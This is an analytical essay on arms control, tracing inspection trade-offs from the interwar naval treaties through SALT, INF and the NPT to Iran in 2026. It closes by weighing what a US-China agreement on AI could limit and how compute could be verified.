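The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that A would rather attack, or race from a stronger position, than keep the agreement. Suppose A would do this once inspections had improved its prospects in a conflict by more than 15. If every 10 percentage points of detection improve those prospects by 3, the chance of detection can be as high as 50 per cent, and both states would accept any level from 17 per cent up to that limit. If every 10 points improve them by 10, the limit is 15 per cent. B cannot safely allow the 17 per cent that A needs, so they make no agreement.

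Inspectors are unnecessary if A's own spies and satellites can detect enough. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspections a closed deal and one with inspections an open deal. An open deal is harder to reach when the weapon is small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to search more places. It is also harder for a secretive state whose army runs the factories, because inspectors there would learn more that is new to their government.

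The model also implies that, without the trade-off, states could reach an agreement however strongly B was tempted to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B begin to arm and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. But the model assumes that B is unlikely to finish arming before A can react. If a weapon could become decisive before then, even perfect monitoring would not protect A.

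### Iraq and the interwar treaties

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not tell alone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes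 by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman are too confident in concluding that, without the trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Inspections endangered Saddam largely because the United States wanted to remove him, so American aims had created much of the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying could avoid this problem, but both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the UN inspection teams gave other governments a reason for distrust.

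The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the great powers' largest warships without any inspections. Outsiders could watch the shipyards, as they could before 1914, so spies and newspapers were enough to reveal serious cheating. The British Admiralty accepted that a small excess in tonnage might escape notice, but was confident it would detect a large one.

Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men and factories that made civil aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Inspection was feasible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919 and Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain's military stocks had fallen so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against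 Germany, and ministers feared that France would lose faith in the guarantee if inspectors saw the shortage. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The powers spent less on large warships for over a decade but never agreed to limit their armies or air forces.

### Missiles in the Cold War

The superpowers recognised the trade-off early. In 1951 the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union usually rejected inspections as espionage. Coe and Vaynman note in an appendix, however, that it accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they would not threaten its military secrets. It therefore probably objected to what inspectors would see rather than to inspection itself. American proposals are less reliable evidence because officials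 sometimes called for inspections they would not have accepted themselves, knowing that Moscow would refuse.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing each side's missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials decided that inspections of some of their own factories would not be in their interest either. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which also produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which could count silos and submarines. They point out that negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see launchers.

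The decisive change may have been rough equality in weapons rather than satellites. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, so it had good reason to refuse, whatever the terms of inspection. By the 1970s the two sides were roughly equal. The limits covered only what was easy to count, however, and both countries went on adding warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep.

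The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a better test, because both rounds concerned the same weapons. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites, so an agreement needed inspectors. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials believed the real purpose was to study their other weapons. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty was to ban, and the SS-25, which it was to allow, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American sites, from those working on radar and stealth aircraft to breakfast cereal factories.

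For the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States developed a factory-gate scanner that measured a missile's second stage through the canister. This was enough to identify an SS-20 without revealing technical details of an SS-25. The United States also dropped its demand for unlimited access and settled for permanent monitoring at one factory in each country and more limited inspections elsewhere.

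Soviet leaders had changed their minds as well. The head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would see "all that shame". The politicians overruled him because they had concluded that the army was mainly hiding its own disorganisation. In December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The scanner made inspections safer, but it does not fully explain the treaty, because the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

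### Which technologies states can limit

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have limited some of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why states have limited some technologies and not others. Military-civilian distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. States need more inspection to catch cheating when the uses are hard to tell apart. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more each inspection reveals about things unrelated to the agreement.

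Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Narrow use (low integration) | Wide use (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors can see |
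| **Military uses hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Long-range rockets became easier to limit as their military and civilian versions diverged. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so American intelligence could find the sites but could not easily tell the two programmes apart. By 1971 it could, because missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe attribute SALT I to this divergence, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that monitored the rockets. Both changes happened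 in the same few years, so it is impossible to tell from SALT I which mattered more.

Space technology became harder to limit. When the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, they did not require inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise such a weapon. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites to repair or sabotage them. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many more tasks.

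The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify, because many spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that closer inspection might expose military and civilian secrets.

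Bad relations cannot fully explain the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons. During the same period, the same two governments signed SALT II, a further agreement on missiles, in June 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. They may have valued the two kinds of weapon differently, but the contrast is good evidence that the technology mattered.

Warships are widely used, but their heavy guns and armour make them easy to recognise. Inspectors in a shipyard would have seen whatever else was under construction, so the naval treaties relied on spies instead. Where states do need inspectors, they can limit where the inspectors go. The 1953 Korean War armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

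This classification supports the theory, but only two episodes fall in the most favourable group, and Vaynman and Volpe had to rate each property as either high or low. The one arms control agreement in the least favourable group, the Biological Weapons Convention, fits their argument. It has no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme while belonging to it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this group too.

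States could make such technologies easier to check by restricting civilian uses as well. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a ban on all motor vehicles between the world wars. Inspectors would not have had to tell military lorries from civilian ones, but every economy would have had to do without motor vehicles.

### The sceptics' case

The strategist Colin Gray argued in his book *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and never can. His "arms control paradox" is that the states with the strongest motives to fight have the least interest in limiting their weapons. In Bauer's summary of the paradox, arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can get it, though Bauer thinks it is still useful.

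Gray's argument still has supporters. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, criticises Americans for assuming that their opponents share their goals. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its number of nuclear warheads after the agreements of 1972, contrary to American expectations. She adds that the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 was followed by a treaty with Russia to reduce offensive forces, not by a new arms race.

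The 1972 agreements capped launchers but not warheads, and both the Soviet Union and the United States were adding warheads. The Soviet increase therefore shows that the agreements were too narrow, not that limits on weapons never work. The events of 2002 are harder for supporters of the ABM Treaty to explain, although Russia was by then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

Keith Payne makes a more damaging criticism in his foreword to Dodge's study, where he argues that American governments hesitate to act on violations because they want to protect the agreement. The repeated game assumes that detection leads to a response. When T is 10, deterring cheating requires at least a 78 per cent chance each year that the rival will both detect it and respond. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheating but their government acts on only 80 per cent of what they find, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8,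 or 72 per cent, and cheating is worthwhile.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had already answered part of Gray's case in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence if it happens, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Enemies can share these interests without liking or trusting each other, because a war can leave both worse off. They can want different things from the same treaty, as supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that other successful agreements have served several purposes at once.

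The repeated game also shows where Gray is right. When T is above 12, rivals want a military lead so much that no amount of inspection can sustain an agreement. At the other extreme, if C were better than T and each side was sure of the other, they would not need one. But when T is 4 or 10, an agreement can prevent a race that would otherwise happen. The Soviet Union and the United States seem to have been in this position for much of the Cold War, since they limited their missiles in 1972 and 1979 while remaining enemies.

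Some supporters argue that arms control can itself improve relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes restraint and political relations as reinforcing each other. Dodge denies that negotiations have ever had this effect. It is hard to tell from the record who is right, because governments also negotiate more when relations are already improving.

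### Agreements in uncertain times

Vaynman argues in her book that enemies become willing to try an arms agreement because of domestic political volatility, meaning a change such as a new leader or public unrest that makes a state's future policy harder to predict. In her view this uncertainty makes agreements more likely, whereas most scholars treat uncertainty as an obstacle to cooperation.

Suppose a closely monitored agreement makes a state worse off by 2 units through inspections and exposed secrets. It brings a benefit of 6 if the rival complies and nothing if the rival cheats and gets caught. If the state thinks its rival is only 10 per cent likely to comply, the agreement has an expected value of 0.6 − 2, or −1.4, so it does not sign. If an upheaval in the rival's politics then leaves the state with no idea whether the new leaders would comply, it may raise its estimate to 50 per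 cent. The expected value becomes 3 − 2, or 1, and the state may now sign.

Vaynman calls this path "risking". In what she calls "hedging", states that have relied on an informal understanding with a cooperative neighbour become less sure of that neighbour, so they write the understanding down and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

The INF Treaty is her opening example. In September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had noted that President Reagan was in political trouble after a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's defeat in the 1986 elections. Each government had reason to think the other might be changing, and the treaty's inspections protected each in case the other was not.

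A simpler explanation is that Gorbachev wanted to cut these missiles and the Americans gradually recognised it. One treaty is not enough evidence to choose between the two accounts, although Vaynman also draws on her full set of agreements and on cases such as India and Pakistan. Her claim is about averages, so a government cannot use it to identify which upheaval is an opportunity for an agreement. Political change in Germany and Japan in the 1930s, for example, led both countries to abandon the naval limits.

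### What a treaty cannot change

A treaty's inspections change what states can observe about each other, and banning a weapon can give them more time to respond to an attack. The INF Treaty did this by removing American missiles that could have reached Moscow with very little warning. Accepting inspections can also reveal something about a state's motives, because a state that plans to cheat has more to lose by letting inspectors in. Refusing them is weaker evidence that a state plans to cheat, as Iraq's case showed.

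A treaty does not remove anarchy, however, so a state can still break it or withdraw. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after Russia violated it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024). By 2021 both countries had also left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory to observe military forces.

A treaty does not change what a rival ultimately wants, which limits how far states can safely disarm. Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that rivals can reduce their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. If they cut their forces too far, one of them may find it worthwhile to attack.

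In Fearon's 2011 model, rivals stop building at three units each if an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms to win and can add one unit unnoticed. A treaty that cut them to two units each would be dangerous, because either could win by secretly adding one. If a state could add four units unnoticed, the safe minimum would rise to nine each. Better inspection therefore lets rivals disarm further, but complete disarmament is unsafe as long as either would attack if it could win.

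## What the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did and did not do

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. Because the consultants did not think inspections alone could prevent cheating, they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread the plants among several countries so that none of them would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

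Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN, made it harsher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto to protect them. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay.

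Each side's plan would have exposed the other side first. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have had both the bomb and a survey of Soviet resources. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed while the Soviet Union could have gone on working in secret. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by mid-1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

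By 1963 Britain and France had joined the United States and the Soviet Union as nuclear powers. That March, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the thought that there might be ten by 1970, and that the 1970s might see 15, 20 or 25 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Four nuclear powers make six pairs that could fight a nuclear war, today's nine make 36, and 25 would make 300. Kennedy was explaining why he still wanted a nuclear test ban, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, so his numbers are a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty.

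### The terms

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a state without nuclear weapons.

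| Article | Commitment | Limits of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| I and II: renunciation | The five will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. All other members will not make or acquire them | A member may still enrich uranium, which brings it closer to a bomb |
| III: safeguards | Members without the bomb let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use | The five do not have to accept inspections |
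| IV: peaceful technology | Every member may develop nuclear energy, and those able to help others should do so | The same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material |
| VI: disarmament | Every member will negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament | There are no deadlines, numbers or inspectors |
| X: withdrawal | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests | The member judges this for itself |

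Many governments thought the terms were unfair. Argentine critics called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, fit seals and cameras, and return to check that none is missing. Inspectors can detect the diversion of declared material this way, but they can't confirm that the state has declared everything. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had done some of its secret nuclear work next to buildings they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though each state decides whether to sign it.

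### Why states without the bomb accepted

Many states wanted a bomb mainly in case their neighbours got one. In *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) argues that governments were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons without assurance that others would comply, and that signs the treaty was working persuaded more of them to join. He gives Australia's and Switzerland's decisions to ratify as examples.

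A state with several neighbours must be very sure of each one before it forgoes the bomb. The exposed state in the earlier assurance game should hold back only if it is at least 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will too. Suppose it has five neighbours that could build a bomb and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to abstain. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five abstain is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the state should arm. If inspections raise its confidence in each neighbour to 98 per cent, the chance rises to 90 per cent, and the state can hold back.

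Transparency also reduces security only slightly for most members, because few parts of an economy or an army use nuclear technology. It reduces security much more for a state that expects an attack on its nuclear plants.

Some states wanted the bomb whatever their neighbours did. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two rival accounts of how the treaty dealt with these states. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that most states keep because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the other, it is a cartel through which the superpowers force weaker states to go without nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither the bargain nor the cartel would have worked alone.

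Suppose 30 states could build a bomb, stopping one determined state takes the superpowers 4 units of effort, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 50 units to them. Coercing all 30 would take 120 units, more than prevention is worth. If 26 comply willingly, coercing the other four takes only 16. But the 26 comply partly because they expect the superpowers to stop those four.

The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States had kept its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union let its allies acquire them, the American alliance would have become weaker relative to the Soviet one.

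They controlled supply as well as demand. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that when no cartel regulates exports, more suppliers enter the market and compete for buyers, which makes bombs easier to build. In 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters took this as a warning and soon agreed on a common list of restrictions. The restrictions made weapons harder to build, but states outside the suppliers' group complained that they also undermined the promise of peaceful technology.

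### West Germany

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but it faced a large Soviet army and did not want to depend entirely on American protection. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, in which West Germany would take part. The Soviet Union objected to anything that brought West Germans closer to the bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how American and Soviet negotiators settled the dispute between 1964 and 1966, which cleared the way for the treaty. The United States gave up the fleet but continued to base nuclear weapons in allied countries under American control.

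West German politicians were furious about the treaty. Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, called it a "new Versailles of cosmic dimensions", according to the journal American Affairs. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from the West German case that a protector may have to threaten to leave, as well as promise protection, to keep an ally from building a bomb. Suppose American protection is worth 60 to West Germany, a bomb without protection 45, and both together 80. If the protection is unconditional, West Germany does better by building a bomb. If building one would certainly end the protection, it does better by abstaining. With these numbers, the threat works if West Germany thinks the United States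 is more than about 57 per cent likely to carry it out.

American officials made such a threat indirectly, by linking their military presence in Europe to the cost of keeping it there. They also made concessions. American Affairs describes loopholes in the treaty that helped win West German acceptance. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975.

The reasons for the superpowers' cooperation are less certain. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned the harm of proliferation from their newly nuclear allies, since France defied the United States within NATO and China broke with the Soviet Union. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), a collection of scholars' reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti replies that Soviet leaders were mainly worried about Germany all along. In his view, cooperation began when the Soviet Union became able to strike the United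 States, which gave both sides a reason to calm the dispute over Europe. The West German case supports Nuti on Soviet motives. It also supports Coe and Vaynman's account of how the regime worked, because neither superpower could have settled West Germany's nuclear status alone.

### Whether the treaty made a difference

The fact that most members have never tried to build a bomb is weak evidence that the treaty works, because states that do not want nuclear weapons have good reason to sign. Imagine 100 countries, of which 80 never want a bomb and 20 do. Each of the 20 has a 20 per cent chance of pursuing one in a given year, whether or not it has joined the treaty. If 76 of the uninterested countries and four of the interested ones join, about 1 per cent of members will pursue a bomb in a given year, compared with 16 per cent of non-members. That gap comes entirely from which countries joined,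 since the treaty does not change any country's behaviour in this example.

The best-known attempt to deal with this problem is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and then matched members with similar non-members. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, which is 83 per cent lower. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

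In the imaginary example, matching would compare the four interested members with the 16 interested non-members and correctly find no difference. Real governments hide their interest in the bomb, so researchers can match them only on what outsiders can see. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, but their tests suggest that any hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Also, so few countries have built a bomb, and they have kept their programmes so secret, that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's findings.

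Comparing members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect. If the superpowers put pressure on states that refused to join, the regime restrained some non-members too. Suppose 10 per cent of states would pursue a bomb each year without the treaty, while with it, 6 per cent of non-members and 1 per cent of members do. The two groups differ by 5 percentage points, although the treaty has reduced the rate among members by 9 points.

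The treaty may have its clearest independent effect when a government changes. Leaders usually cannot bind their successors, but by joining the treaty they partly can. Later leaders who want a bomb can legally withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to states that might impose sanctions or attack. The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

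### Outsiders and a withdrawal

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea, the only country to have left, joined in 1985, had disputes with inspectors in the 1990s, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This record is less impressive because the states that wanted a bomb most either stayed out or left.

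Inspections gave other governments about ten years' warning of a North Korean bomb. They tried an agreement in 1994, and later sanctions and talks, but none was willing to risk a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. The warning and the treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal were of little use because these governments had no response they preferred to letting North Korea build a bomb.

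### Iran in 2026

Iran is still a member of the treaty, but it has not let IAEA inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 since the attacks. The inspectors have been unable to verify its stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium in that time, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). They did visit the Bushehr power station in September 2026. Iran told the agency that it was committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allowed, but could not discuss this while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also asked the agency to keep the information it gathered confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme.

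On 9 September members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its report shows what Iran wants others to believe. On 13 November the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, had called for a review of Iran's membership of the treaty and for a "necessary" deterrent. The Russian magazine Profile reported that by 23 November members of parliament had registered bills to withdraw from the treaty, and that one member, Ebrahim Azizi, said there was the will to pass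 them.

Iran may be hiding a weapons effort, and it may also have good reason to fear that inspectors' findings would guide the next attack. Refusing access is consistent with both, as it was in Iraq. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model this kind of standoff. Without a deal, the state that feels threatened watches the programme and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. The outcome then depends heavily on chance, because the programme may advance unnoticed or the watching state may attack by mistake. They also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation, perhaps because a government confident of seeing a bomb coming puts off acting, which gives the programme more time.

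The attacks may also affect other members. Accepting inspections is valuable partly because a state that can prove its compliance should have less to fear. Two nuclear-armed states bombed sites under safeguards, so this protection now looks weaker, especially to a state with powerful enemies. But Israel also bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq in 1981, and the treaty gained many members afterwards. Iranian withdrawal would be a more serious test, particularly if Iran's neighbours then began to doubt that they could safely go without a bomb.

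### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. At the last three reviews, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026, they failed to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle in 2026 was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be named, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not ask members to decide on the document. He then sought agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

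The lack of an agreed document does not change any state's legal obligations, although Viet called a third failure "disastrous". The treaty also survived 1975 and 1980, when observers thought it was in serious trouble. Enforcement of the treaty is a better reason for concern. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation between the superpowers held the regime together and that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding it. In the 2017 reviews, Julia Macdonald asked whether China would be as willing as the Soviet Union had been to help police other states. The dispute over Iran suggests that it may not be.

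Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers did cooperate to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. States without the bomb wanted a promise to resume arms control negotiations urgently, but the final version called only for "constructive dialogue". The next review conference is due in 2031.

### Which agreement a contest over AI resembles

The treaty did not stop the race between the states that already had the bomb. On the day it opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks on limiting missiles, so the treaty's disarmament promise may have had some influence. But the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and its peak in the 1980s. The limits the superpowers accepted came from bilateral agreements, from SALT I to New START.

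The United States and China are both advanced in AI, and neither can order the other to stop. Their position is much closer to the superpowers' in 1972 than to Australia's or Switzerland's when those countries were deciding whether to join the NPT.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | American-Soviet limits | An agreement between two AI powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Most members had no bomb | Both sides had large arsenals | Both have advanced AI; neither has superintelligence |
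| What a party gives up | For most, the option of a bomb; for the five, very little | Part of a force it has or plans | Part of a capability it is still developing |
| Who can punish a violator | Much stronger states, acting together | Mainly the other party | Mainly the other party |
| What each side fears most | A neighbour's secret bomb | A rival pulling ahead | A rival pulling ahead, or either side losing control |

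*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, also treats SALT as the more hopeful precedent and the Baruch Plan as a warning that countries resist giving up sovereignty.

SALT is a better comparison than the NPT, but it makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a state has a secure second-strike capability. A superpower could therefore accept a cap without giving up much safety. They see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so a state that accepted a cap on AI might give up more. Another difference is that private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

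The NPT is a better precedent for superintelligence than for military AI, because nobody has superintelligence yet and an agreement not to build it would not divide the parties into permanent haves and have-nots. Argentina and Brazil were in a similar position. Both had nuclear programmes but no weapons, and each suspected the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material, and they later joined the NPT. But they were also under pressure from stronger states, and there is no stronger state to put the same pressure on the United States and China.

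The NPT is a closer model for keeping powerful AI from third countries. American export controls on chips resemble the nuclear suppliers' restrictions, but the chip controls target the United States' main rival. Both superpowers supported keeping nuclear weapons from other states. If the United States and China saw the spread of powerful AI as a threat to both, they might cooperate to prevent it while still competing with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1968 while continuing their own arms race.

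## What a treaty on AI could limit and how it could be checked

An AI agreement between the United States and China could limit conduct, such as letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch. It could also limit particular weapons, the compute used to train AI models, or the spread of chips and models to other countries. What it limits would determine what inspectors need to see.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector would have to see | Main difficulty |
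|---|---|---|
| Conduct: people keep control of nuclear launches, or approve every attack on a person | Nuclear command systems; records of who approved each attack | Armed forces will not open these to a rival, so a violation may come to light only after the damage |
| Weapons: a ban on drones that choose human targets by themselves | The drones and the software they run | A software update can add the banned ability after the inspectors leave |
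| Compute: a cap on the calculations used to train a model | Data centres, their chips and the work the chips do | Hidden chips, and new methods that need fewer chips |
| Spread: limits on who may have advanced chips or models | Factory output, sales records and where the chips end up; the security of stored models | Smuggling and theft; nobody can recall a published model |

### Limits on conduct and on weapons

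Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to limit how rivals use AI than what AI they own, since other governments can observe the effects of an action. They accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. This is a serious drawback for a rule that people must control nuclear launches, because the first visible violation might be a nuclear war. Such a rule can still hold without inspection if each government would keep people in control anyway. A state whose weapons can survive a first strike gains little by automating its launch decision, and several governments have already promised not to do so.

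A rule against attacking people without human approval would be harder to keep, because a side that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. Wreckage can show what kind of drone carried out an attack, but usually not whether an operator approved the target. The attacker's records might show this, but the attacker could alter them.

Negotiators could try to limit the weapons instead. Like the 1972 cap on missile launchers, a drone treaty could apply to something inspectors can measure, such as range or explosive charge. But that would restrict piloted drones, which armies now depend on, as well as autonomous ones.

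Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why AI systems are harder to inspect than nuclear missiles. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

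### The forecast that AI cannot be limited

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe predicted that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that a system has a military purpose will lie deep in its code, and an inspector who could read the code would learn about many other weapons and products.

This forecast fits targeting software well. A program that finds lorries in satellite images can serve a relief agency or an artillery battery, and an army has good reason to hide how its own version works. The forecast is less apt for the training of the largest models, because if an agreement limited all large training runs, inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Such a limit would also deny civilian users better models.

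Large training runs need equipment that is hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, notes that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough for such runs. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

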